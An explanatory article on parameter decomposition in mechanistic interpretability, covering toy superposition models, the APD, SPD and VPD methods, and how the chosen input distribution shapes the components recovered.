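# How the choice of input data shapes the components found by parameter decomposition

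## What parameter decomposition tries to find

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for taking apart a trained neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms such networks have learned. The methods write the network's weights, the numbers set during training, as a sum of components, and look for a sum in which only a few components matter for any one input. Each component is meant to capture one mechanism, a separable piece of the computation the network has learned. Work on these methods leaves open the philosophical question of whether networks larger than toy examples contain such pieces at all.

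### Weights, activations and rank

A network turns an input into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and transforms that vector step by step. In most steps, it multiplies the current vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Wx$. Between these multiplications, it applies simple nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network uses the same weights for every input, so only the activations change.

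The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one. Such a matrix is the product $UV^\top$ of a column vector and a row vector, and it acts on an input $x$ as $UV^\top x = U(V^\top x)$. Here $V^\top x$ is a single number, the amount of the direction $V$ present in $x$, and the result is the direction $U$ scaled by that number. A rank-one matrix therefore reads from one direction and writes to one direction, whatever the input. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A matrix of rank two or more can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the matrix alone does not determine which rank-one components to choose.

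The parts that designers build into a neural network are often poor units for explaining it. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has attention layers, in which several parallel "heads" move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, in which a large number of neurons process each position. Early interpretability work studied these heads and neurons one at a time. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the same finding for attention heads, along with signs that some representations span several layers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives polysemanticity as the reason the field moved to other units.

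The case against neurons is weaker than it once looked, however. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. Earlier comparisons had measured neurons at the output of the MLP layer. Measuring them one matrix earlier, directly after the nonlinear function, made the sets about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of scoring each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. That is about as compact as the sets built from sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for learning new units from activations. Each of these neurons may also contribute to other tasks, so the result is compatible with polysemanticity, but it does mean that neurons are often, but not always,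 poor units.

Some of the evidence about attention heads comes from parameter decomposition itself. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model with six heads in each attention layer. In the layer they studied most closely, most of the parts that help determine where the model attends had weight in every head. They treat this as indirect evidence, since a part's weight in a head may not affect what that head does. In a more direct test, they removed such parts one at a time. Most removals barely changed the average attention, but removing one part that was spread over several heads sharply reduced attention to the most recent words.

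### Five features in two dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network can represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions to hold them in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a network small enough to draw. It takes five input numbers, one for each feature, squeezes them into two, and tries to restore the original five:

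$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with two rows and five columns, and $b$ is a list of five biases. Column $c$ of $W$, written $W_c$, is the direction in the plane that represents feature $c$.

The network represented the features differently depending on how often they occurred. When all five were usually present, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

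Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere, but the network can remove the interference when only one feature is active. Suppose the columns of $W$ have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The dot product of two neighbouring columns is about 0.31, and that of two columns further apart is about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then $W^\top Wx$ is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero as well. The bias also lowers the output for feature 1, but slightly longer columns make up for this. The scheme fails when several features are active together and their interference adds up. If each feature is active on only 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only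 about 8% of inputs.

What are the mechanisms of this network? Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose the columns of $W$. For each feature $c$ they define a matrix that keeps column $c$ and has zeros everywhere else:

$$Z^{(c)} = W_c\, e_c^\top,$$

where $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Each $Z^{(c)}$ has rank one. It reads the value of feature $c$ and writes it along the direction $W_c$. The five matrices add up to $W$ exactly. Suppose now that only feature $c$ is active, and put $Z^{(c)}$ in place of $W$ throughout the network. The hidden vector $h$ stays the same, because the other columns were being multiplied by zero anyway. On the way out, the replacement discards the interference with the other four features, which the bias and the ReLU would have suppressed in any case. The output hardly changes, so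 on this input one column does all the work.

Singular value decomposition, the standard tool for splitting a matrix into rank-one parts, cannot find this answer. It requires the parts' writing directions to be perpendicular, and in a plane at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so it returns at most two parts for a network with five mechanisms. For a regular pentagon, the choice of those two parts is also arbitrary, because they are equally strong and any rotation of the pair is equally valid. Under every rotation, each part mixes at least four of the five features.

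Parameter decomposition avoids this limit because it looks for components in the space of the network's weights. It treats all the weights as one long vector, and each component is a vector of the same length. The matrix $W$ has ten entries, so this space has ten dimensions and can hold five independent components, even though the directions they write to all lie in a plane.

### Four demands on a decomposition

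The split into columns has several properties that any parameter decomposition should have. Braun and colleagues started from the principle that the best description of something is the shortest, and listed three requirements. The later work on language models lists four.

The components must sum to the network's original weights. This is a stricter test than matching the network's outputs. Different weights can produce the same outputs, so a decomposition that matched only the outputs might describe a different network.

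The decomposition should need as few parts as possible on any one input. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers but still correspond to a single vector in weight space. On a text that doesn't use the fact, an analyst should be able to ablate that vector (remove it from the weights) without changing the output. A list of the network's neurons would also account for all the weights, but it would be needlessly long, and its entries would be polysemantic.

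Ablating the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. Suppose one part raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues also want this requirement because it stops a method from replacing one broad mechanism with dozens of narrow parts, each fitted to particular activations, and counting only one as needed at a time. The output would be right with all the others switched off, but switching some back on would add their contributions, making the output too large and pointing it in the wrong direction.

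Finally, each part should be simple, since otherwise the whole network would count as a single component. The first method penalised parts that had high rank or spanned many layers, while its successors use only rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece is not necessarily simple, because two unrelated pieces that write to the same direction $U$ add up to $U(V_1+V_2)^\top$, which is also rank one. The most recent full method therefore adds a penalty on pieces that are needed too often.

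These demands can conflict, so each method minimises a weighted mixture of them. The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025), uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, then trains a preset number of the top contributors to reproduce that output. Every APD component takes as much memory as the entire network, and the method works only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) looks instead for subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces $UV^\top$ of a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, and those that act together can be grouped into a larger component afterwards. SPD trains a small auxiliary network to predict which subcomponents an input needs, and tests the prediction by removing random amounts of the others.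 Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, May 2026) also searches for the removals that do the most damage. It was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model, apart from the matrices that convert between words and vectors. The model has four layers and 28 million parameters outside its word embeddings. VPD found 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a variant that explains only the computation used on a chosen subset of inputs and leaves the rest in an unexplained remainder. It was applied to models with up to 85 million parameters outside their word embeddings.

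### Recovering the columns

The researchers first tested APD on the five-feature network because they knew what answer they wanted. They matched each column of $W$ with the component whose corresponding column was closest in direction, then averaged the cosines of the angles between them, where 1 means perfect alignment. They also compared the lengths of the matched columns. Later work tested SPD on the same network, and both methods also decomposed a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

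| Method | Toy network | Mean max cosine similarity | Length relative to true column |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| APD | 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| SPD | 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| SPD | 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD got the directions almost exactly right but made the columns about a tenth too short in the smaller network. Braun and colleagues suspect this happens because APD trades off simplicity against reproducing the output, and that interference makes it worse. They also found the five-feature case brittle, and it worked only after they changed how they computed the contributions. The shortening almost disappeared with SPD.

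The scores compare one column at a time and ignore whatever else the matching component contains, so an undivided copy of $W$ would score a perfect 1 on both. The evidence that the methods separated the columns therefore comes from the components themselves. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD twenty subcomponents, five ended up with one column each, and the other fifteen shrank to almost nothing.

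The methods can find the columns, but infinitely many other sums also equal $W$, so a further constraint is needed to single the columns out. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) observes that the weights alone do not determine which parts a model uses, and takes the missing constraint from the model's activations. In APD and its successors, the constraint comes from the second requirement, that few parts be needed on each input. Braun and colleagues apply this requirement to the inputs on which the network was trained. In the toy network, a column is idle only when its feature is zero. If all five features are present in every input, no column is ever idle, even though the weights are the same. Which parts count as needed therefore depends on the set of inputs, and the analyst has to choose that set.

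## How causal importance is defined, and where the input distribution enters

Whether a network needs a given component on a given input is a question about that one input. Suppose somebody already has a finished decomposition, $\theta=\sum_c P_c$, where $\theta$ is the list of all the network's weights and each $P_c$ is a component. Write $f(x\mid\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. The ablation effect of a set $S$ of components is the change in output that results from removing all of them:

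$$E_S(x)=D\Big(f(x\mid\theta),\ f\big(x\mid\theta-\textstyle\sum_{c\in S}P_c\big)\Big).$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two outputs. For language models it is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one predicted probability distribution is from another and equals 0 when they are identical. Computing $E_S(x)$ takes only two runs of the network on $x$ and uses no other input.

Nobody knows the components in advance, so the methods start from arbitrary ones and adjust them step by step to lower a loss averaged over many inputs. The result therefore depends on which inputs are in the average. Braun and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of minimality, which requires the fewest components that reproduce what the network does "on its training distribution", meaning the inputs it learned from and their frequencies. The formulas that implement this definition,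 however, can be applied to any collection of inputs.

Importance can't be tested completely, even for a single input, because $C$ components have $2^C$ subsets to remove, and partial removals add infinitely many more cases. Each method therefore estimates importance, and some methods bring other inputs into the estimate earlier than others do.

### Attribution by gradients

APD replaces the removal with a prediction based on the gradient, the rate at which each output changes as each weight changes. With $d$ outputs, the attribution of component $c$ on input $x$ is

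$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum, over all the weights, estimates how much output $o$ would change if the component were removed, assuming that the output responds linearly. The rest of the formula takes the root mean square of these estimates over the outputs.

In the five-feature network, the attribution picks out the right component but overstates its effect almost threefold. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, and the bias is just below −0.31, the ReLU switches off the other four outputs. The other four columns then correctly get an attribution of exactly 0. For column 1, the estimated drop in output 1 is 2, because the column acts twice, once on the way into the plane and once on the way out. But output 1 is only about 0.69, and removing the column brings it to 0. The estimate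 can also be too low. Braun and colleagues mention attention heads that already put nearly all their weight on one position, where the gradient is close to zero even if a removal would change a great deal.

The attribution $A_c(x)$ depends on $x$ alone, but whether a component counts as active on $x$ also depends on the rest of the batch. APD ranks the attributions for all inputs in a batch together and keeps the highest, a rule called batch top-k. In one toy experiment, the inputs had 100 features, each active 1% of the time, and a batch held 256 inputs. Braun and colleagues kept 1.28 components per input on average, or about 328 per batch, so that almost no batch would have more active features than components kept. Because the limit applies to the whole batch, an input with four active features can have four active components. However, a component with a middling attribution may count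 as active on an input in one batch and inactive on the same input in the next, because the other 255 inputs have changed. APD sums the active components into a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$ and trains them to make $D(f(x\mid\theta),f(x\mid\kappa(x)))$ small.

The network in that experiment computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and a second matrix carries the neurons' results to the output. APD split this second matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD later found 50 pieces that are important together whatever the input, which makes them in effect one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's answer is correct and attribute APD's to a badly chosen number of places. If they are right, the measure of importance, like the choice of inputs, can change the components even when the network and its task stay the same.

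### Gradients towards a reference output

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decompose gradients instead of the weights themselves to look for directions in weight space that matter a lot for some inputs and little for others. The weights of a trained network can move in many directions without making it perform worse on its training data. They argue that there are probably even more such directions for a subset of those data.

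For each input $x$, the method draws a second input at random and takes the network's output on it as a reference, $y_r$. It then computes

$$G(x,y_r)=\nabla_\theta\,D\big(f(x\mid\theta),\,y_r\big),$$

the direction in weight space that moves the output on $x$ away from the reference fastest. One learned matrix, $V^{\text{in}}$, converts this gradient into a short list of scores, one per component. The method keeps only the largest scores in the batch (the top 10% in the published experiments), and a second learned matrix, $V^{\text{out}}$, turns them back into a gradient. Training makes the rebuilt gradient as close as possible to the original. The columns of $V^{\text{out}}$ are the components, and the impact of component $k$ on input $x$ is the size of its score,

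$$I_k(x,y_r)=\big|V^{\text{in}}_{k}\,G(x,y_r)\big|,$$

averaged over many references.

Here even a component's importance on a single input depends on a distribution, because the reference outputs come from randomly sampled inputs. If $D$ is the squared error, every term of the gradient contains a factor $f_o(x\mid\theta)-y_{r,o}$, the difference between the two outputs. If all the chosen inputs give the same value for some output, that factor is zero, and a component that affects only that output gets a score of zero, however much that output depends on it. Chrisman and colleagues also considered two fixed references, a uniform output and the average output. They judged a random sample to be the least biased of the three, though they did not test this rigorously. They leave open whether a decomposition should include a circuit that is relevant to every output, a kind of "scaffolding". They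 also point out that an analyst could replace the random pairs with curated ones to isolate a single behaviour, in which case the choice of pairs would largely determine what the method can find.

These components need not add up to the network's weights, and even their signs are arbitrary. On the five-feature network, the method nevertheless recovered five directions nearly parallel to the original ones, leaving 19% of the gradient unexplained. The error comes from inputs on which several features are active and interfere. Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a small language model, using 10,000 snippets of children's stories. The error rose to 40%, but many of the 100 components were easy to interpret. One has its largest effects on the word that follows "Once upon". The stories obviously influenced that component, but the model was also trained on stories of this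 kind, so the result can't separate the influence of the decomposition data from that of the training data.

### Importance as room for removal

SPD and VPD define importance by how much of a component an analyst may remove. Each subcomponent $c$ has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on each input, and an ablation test multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\in[0,1].$$

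The mask can therefore take any value from $g_c(x)$ to 1. An importance of 0 allows any degree of removal, an importance of 1 allows none, and an importance of 0.95 allows a cut of up to 5%. The masked matrix is $W'(r)=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top$, and the importances are valid on $x$ if

$$f(x\mid W'(r))\approx f(x\mid W)\quad\text{for every choice of } r.$$

Setting every importance to 1 satisfies this trivially, so the methods look for the smallest values that still do.

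Causal importance differs from the effect of ablating a single component. Suppose two components each add 1 to a quantity that the network caps at 1. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both reduces the quantity to 0. The condition above holds exactly when the two importances add up to at least 1. If the penalty is the sum of the squared importances, an even split has a penalty of 0.5, while giving all the importance to one component has a penalty of 1. With the exponent 0.4, which VPD reaches at the end of training, the penalty for the even split rises to about 1.52 and the other stays at 1. One component then gets importance 1 and the other 0, and this input doesn't determine which. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that causal importance and ablation effect can differ, because networks sometimes repair themselves after a removal. A subcomponent can therefore be causally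 important for an output that the network would still produce without it.

The definition so far covers one input and a fixed list of subcomponents. Searching for the smallest valid importances for every input would take far too long, so both methods use their auxiliary networks to predict them. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own tiny predictor, which receives a single number, the inner activation $V_c^\top x$. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers with a predictor suited to sequences. It also introduced a loss function for faithful decomposition over only a few examples. VPD uses one large predictor for all subcomponents, which receives the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the text.

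Cao and colleagues define a component as a reading direction, a writing direction and the predictor, which is the function that determines when the component takes part. Under this definition, two decompositions with identical rank-one matrices could still describe the network's mechanisms differently if their predictors were trained on different inputs.

### The VPD objective, term by term

VPD adjusts the subcomponents and the predictor together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms. These are the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model:

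| Term | Coefficient | What it is computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Outputs on the chosen inputs, under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Outputs on the chosen inputs, under damaging masks |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | Predicted importances on the chosen inputs |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | How often each subcomponent is important across the chosen inputs |
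| Penalty on the remainder | 10,000,000 | The weights alone |

Stochastic reconstruction draws each $r_c$ at random between 0 and 1 and compares the masked network with the original. For a batch of $B$ texts,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\mid W),\,f(x_b\mid W'(r_b))\big).$$

Each training step uses one random draw and masks a random selection of the model's 24 matrices. The term is an unweighted average over the texts in the collection, so a kind of text that appears twice as often counts twice as much.

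Adversarial reconstruction uses the same comparison but searches for values of $r$ that do the most damage, since random draws seldom hit on the worst combinations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\mid W),\,f(x_b\mid W'(r))\big).$$

The maximum over masks is taken outside the average over texts. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this because a search that could tune its masks to each text might exploit harmless noise. When they evaluate a decomposition, all the texts in a batch share one set of values for building the masks. During training, these values carry over from batch to batch, and an optimiser updates them three times per batch to increase the damage. The resulting masks are therefore the worst for the collection of texts as a whole, and a different collection could have different worst masks. Unlike the stochastic term, this term can't be split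 into a separate contribution from each text.

Importance minimality averages the predicted importances themselves, summed over all subcomponents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t}\sum_{c}g_{b,t,c}^{\,p},$$

where $t$ runs over the $T$ positions in a text and the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The vectors $U$ and $V$ do not appear in it. It affects them only indirectly, because lower importances allow harsher masks, and the reconstruction terms then push the subcomponents into a form that can withstand them. Frequency minimality, a smaller penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, depends on counts across the batch, so it too ties the texts together.

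The last term concerns the remainder $\Delta=W-\sum_cU_cV_c^\top$, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents leave out. The penalty is the mean of its squared entries, over all $N$ decomposed weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}\big(\Delta^{l}_{ij}\big)^2.$$

This formula does not include the input, so it trains the remainder to be small whatever the data. VPD also masks the remainder, with its importance fixed at zero, so the reconstruction terms train it to be irrelevant on the chosen inputs.

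The data-free term shapes the components less than its share of the loss suggests. At the end of training it contributed about 24.0 to a total loss of 24.62, but a great many different sets of subcomponents would score just as well on it. Training began with 400 steps on this term alone, which fitted the subcomponents to sum to the weights without running the model on any text. The remaining 400,000 steps, all on text, determined which of the possible sums the method returned.

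### How little the weights settle

Without the terms that need inputs, the only remaining constraints are that the subcomponents add up to the weights and that each has rank one. APD had even fewer constraints that didn't depend on data, since its penalty on complicated components applied only to those active on the current inputs.

A line of algebra shows how loose the two constraints are. Put the writing directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the reading directions as the columns of $V$, so that $W=UV^\top$. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

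$$W=(UR)\,(R^{-1}V^\top).$$

Pairing the columns of $UR$ with the rows of $R^{-1}V^\top$ gives a new list of rank-one pieces with the same sum. Each $R$ gives a different decomposition unless it only reorders or rescales the vectors.

Components can sum to a network's weights without having anything to do with the network. Braun and colleagues imagine using the weights of specialist networks as components, where each specialist is good at one of the original network's tasks but is built quite differently inside. One more component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, makes the total equal the original weights. Restricting components to rank one doesn't prevent this. We can subtract any rank-one matrices from $W$ and split the remainder into further rank-one components. If enough components are allowed, every rank-one matrix belongs to some valid decomposition of $W$.

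Inputs have to do the choosing, and the five-feature network shows how they can choose differently. Turn its pentagon so that no corner lies on an axis. Besides the split of $W$ into five columns there is then a split into two rows, in which one piece keeps the top row and the other keeps the bottom row. Both splits consist of rank-one pieces and both leave no remainder. Ignoring interference, the column split needs one piece for every active feature, while the row split needs both of its pieces whenever any feature is active. If each feature is active with probability $q$, independently of the others, the average numbers of pieces needed are

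$$5q\quad\text{for the columns},\qquad 2\big(1-(1-q)^5\big)\quad\text{for the rows}.$$

When features are active 10% of the time, splitting the weights into columns requires 0.50 pieces on average, and splitting them into rows requires 0.82. When features are active half the time, the averages are 2.50 for columns and 1.94 for rows. The order reverses at an activation probability of about 0.35. A method that chose the split requiring fewer pieces on average would therefore return columns on sparse inputs and rows on dense ones, even though the weights are the same.

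### Predictions outside the chosen inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues complain, among other things, that activation-based methods make it hard to predict how a model's algorithm will perform on a different distribution. Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because its subcomponents are pieces of the weights, and together with the remainder they reproduce the network exactly on any input. However, the predicted importances are not guaranteed to be correct on every input.

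VPD's predictor is an eight-layer transformer. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, against 28 million in the part of the language model it describes. It was trained on roughly 13 billion positions of text from the Pile, the dataset also used to train the language model. Given code in a rare programming language or text in an invented script, it will still output an importance for each of the 38,912 subcomponents, but these values are extrapolations from the Pile. The definition of importance still applies to such inputs, though the predictions may not satisfy it.

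SPD uses simpler predictors. In its five-feature network, each one maps a single number, the inner activation, to an importance. The features in the data lie between 0 and 1, so training constrains this mapping only over a limited range. An input with a feature value of 3 or −1 falls outside that range. VPD rescales each activation vector to a standard size before passing it to the predictor, which handles inputs that are merely too large, but not unfamiliar directions or combinations.

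On new inputs, it is easier to catch the predictor underestimating a subcomponent's importance than overestimating it. If the predictor gives a low importance to a subcomponent that the network needs, some permitted masks will change the output, and an analyst who tries enough masks can notice. If it gives a high importance to a subcomponent that the network does not need, the masks leave that subcomponent in place and the output is still reconstructed well. The account of the computation then includes an unnecessary subcomponent, which an analyst can only discover by trying to remove more subcomponents. An analyst can also keep the subcomponents and re-optimise the importances for the inputs being studied, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they prune the model for specific behaviours. This corrects the importances, but the subcomponents are still the ones that suited the original data.

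### Three properties of a distribution

The formulas point to three properties of the chosen inputs that can affect the components.

The input distribution enters partly by determining which activations occur. A subcomponent acts on an activation $x$ only through the number $V_c^\top x$. If that number is zero throughout the data, masking the subcomponent changes no output, so both reconstruction terms are the same whether it is a mechanism or an arbitrary slice of the matrix.

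The input distribution also determines which mechanisms occur together. If the network needs two subcomponents of the same matrix on exactly the same inputs, their importances are always both 1 or both 0. An analyst could then often replace the pair with two different mixtures of it without changing the sum or the number of pieces needed. The 50 pieces that SPD found in the toy network's second matrix behave this way. They add up to the right matrix, but their individual directions follow no particular pattern. In the discussion of *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post that announced VPD, one participant expects similar trouble in language models when many circuits in one layer are used at every position of every text, or when the use of different circuits is perfectly correlated.

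The third is how often each mechanism occurs. A behaviour found at one position in a million has a millionth of the weight in the average reconstruction loss, so its training signal is faint. The frequency penalty depends directly on such counts. Frequency alone changed the choice between rows and columns, even though the features remained independent and every combination of them could still occur.

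## Directions in the weights that the chosen inputs never test

Inputs test a weight matrix only along the directions their activations contain. If a direction is missing from the activations of every chosen input, training does not determine what the components do along it. Braun and colleagues required idle components to be removable in any combination, but the methods can check this only on the inputs the analyst supplies.

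### A two-by-two example

Take the matrix $W=\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$, which doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second. Suppose that every chosen input is a multiple of $(1,0)^\top$. For any number $t$, the matrix splits into a component and a remainder:

$$P_t=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&t\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2t\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_t=W-P_t=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2t\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

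For every value of $t$, the component maps the input $(a,0)^\top$ to $(2a,0)^\top$, as $W$ does, and the remainder maps it to zero. Removing some or all of the remainder therefore doesn't change the output for this input.

The choice of $t$ matters on the input $(0,1)^\top$. The full matrix returns $(0,3)^\top$, but without the component it returns $(-2t,3)^\top$. Ablating the component therefore has no effect on this input if $t=0$, but moves the first coordinate from 0 to $-10$ if $t=5$. Requiring the parts to sum to the weights doesn't determine $t$, because $P_t+\Delta_t=W$ for every $t$. Penalizing the remainder doesn't determine it either, because $\Delta_t has rank one and a method can store it as a second subcomponent, leaving a remainder of zero.

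More inputs can settle $t$, but different inputs settle it differently. Suppose the analyst adds a second group of inputs, all multiples of $(s,1)^\top$. On $(s,1)^\top$ the component returns $(2(s+t),0)^\top$, so it is idle only if $t=-s$. With that value, every input needs just one of the two pieces, and with any other value the second group needs both. If the second group consists of multiples of $(0,1)^\top$, the best choice is $t=0$. If it consists of multiples of $(1,1)^\top$, the best choice is $t=-1$, and the two pieces are

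$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both splits add up to the same $W$. The first group of inputs gives no reason to prefer either.

The same argument works for a matrix of any size. If the activations entering it span $k$ of its $n$ input dimensions, an analyst can add to any reading direction $V$ a vector $z$ perpendicular to all those activations, and $(V+z)^\top x=V^\top x$ for every activation $x$ in the data. The outputs therefore leave $n-k$ dimensions of each reading direction undetermined. Harsher masks on the same inputs don't help determine them, because a mask only multiplies $V^\top x$. Deep networks are a partial exception, since masks on early matrices change the activations entering later ones and can push them in new directions. The data constrain the writing direction $U$ as long as the subcomponent is needed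 on some input, but if $V^\top x$ is always zero, $U$ is undetermined too.

### Five features and an identity matrix

In their work on SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues built a variant of the five-feature network that makes the problem easy to see. They inserted a two-by-two identity matrix $I$ between the step into the plane and the step out of it:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x+b).$$

The identity leaves the hidden vector unchanged, but it has rank two, so it takes two rank-one pieces to build, and almost every input needs both. Bushnaq and colleagues checked that SPD would not split a simple linear map into ever finer pieces when it had more subcomponents than it needed. Each feature was present on 5% of inputs during both training and decomposition. SPD found five subcomponents for $W$, one per feature, and two for the identity. The older method, APD, failed on this network.

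Vigouroux and Sharkey used the network to show what happens when the data contain fewer features. They decomposed the matrix into the plane (the encoder) and the matrix out of it (the decoder) separately. With all five features in the data, the encoder and decoder each split into one subcomponent per feature, and the identity again split into two subcomponents that were always needed.

They then ran ordinary parameter decomposition on inputs in which only feature 2 was ever active. The activations entering the encoder now span one dimension out of five. A subcomponent that handles them correctly has the form

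$$W_2\begin{pmatrix}a_1&1&a_3&a_4&a_5\end{pmatrix},$$

where $W_2$ is the direction that represents feature 2 and the other four numbers can be anything. This is the two-by-two example with four values of $t$ instead of one. If feature 4 alone is active, with value 1, ablating the subcomponent shifts the hidden vector by $a_4W_2$, although feature 4 has nothing to do with feature 2.

The run also produced many dead subcomponents, which aren't needed on any of the inputs but still have nonzero weights for the other four features. They appear because all the subcomponents must add up to $W$. For each other feature $j$, the remaining subcomponents must add up to $W_j-a_jW_2$, and no input constrains how they divide this sum. A large subcomponent in a narrow decomposition is therefore not necessarily a mechanism.

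Next, Vigouroux and Sharkey tried their own targeted method on feature 2. This method also runs inputs from the network's wider data and penalises subcomponents that are needed there, which pushes the four free numbers towards zero. It returned one subcomponent for each matrix. The encoder and decoder subcomponents resembled those from the decomposition on all five features. The identity subcomponent maps the direction of feature 2 to itself, so it is only part of the identity. When they targeted features 1, 2 and 3 together, the method recovered the whole identity. Two features would have been enough, because the directions of any two corners of a regular pentagon span the plane.

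The slice is correct for feature 2, but ablating it still affects other features. In the regular pentagon with a bias of −0.31, suppose feature 1 is next to feature 2 and is the only active feature, with value 1. Removing the slice $W_2W_2^\top$ from the identity lowers output 1 from 0.69 to 0.59 and raises the output for feature 1's other neighbour from 0 to 0.25. The network passes every feature through the identity, so removing part of it should damage more than one feature. The side effect in the narrow run had a different cause, because the damage to feature 4 depended on $a_4$, a number that the method could have set to anything.

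Vigouroux and Sharkey offer the comparison as an illustration and give no error scores for it, but the algebra predicts the pattern they found.

### Two sentences in GPT-2-small

In November 2025, eight months before the targeted method appeared, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs decomposed a real language model on just two sentences. Their paper, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, first adapts SPD to transformers. SPD's predictors use only one position in the text at a time, so in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" they can give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Riggs put a small attention network in front of the predictors so that they can use other positions too. They also added a reconstruction loss that sets every mask exactly to its predicted importance, which gives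 a less noisy training signal than random masks.

They tested this version on a toy transformer with two attention layers of one head each. The model reads 64 tokens (the units into which a model divides text) from a vocabulary of 128. A special marker token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker, and this records at the token's position that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity. Models that continue repeated patterns this way are said to have an induction head.

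Christensen and Riggs decomposed the model on sequences of the same kind, with 100 subcomponents available per matrix. Five of the six matrices they list used one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the token's identity in the second layer, used eleven, about five of them at a time. They believe it needs more because it has to distinguish 128 tokens. The subcomponents were important almost exactly at the positions the two-step account predicts.

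With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's outputs had a KL divergence of about 0.0001 from the original model's. The attention pattern in the second layer also matched closely, with a divergence of 0.002, but the divergence in the first layer was 0.385, which fits the account less well. The first layer probably diverged more because the loss counted only the prediction at the final token, so its attention at other positions could change without penalty. The choice of which outputs to score can also leave parts of a computation untested, even when the inputs are varied.

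Christensen and Riggs trained a decomposition of GPT-2-small, a twelve-layer language model, for 20,000 steps on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model predicts the last word of both correctly. They used a predictor that takes the whole activation vector at a single position as input, instead of the attention-based one. They found 96 active subcomponents. Three of these, all in the first layer's MLP, were each specific to one athlete. Two responded to "obe" and "Bryant", and one to "Woods".

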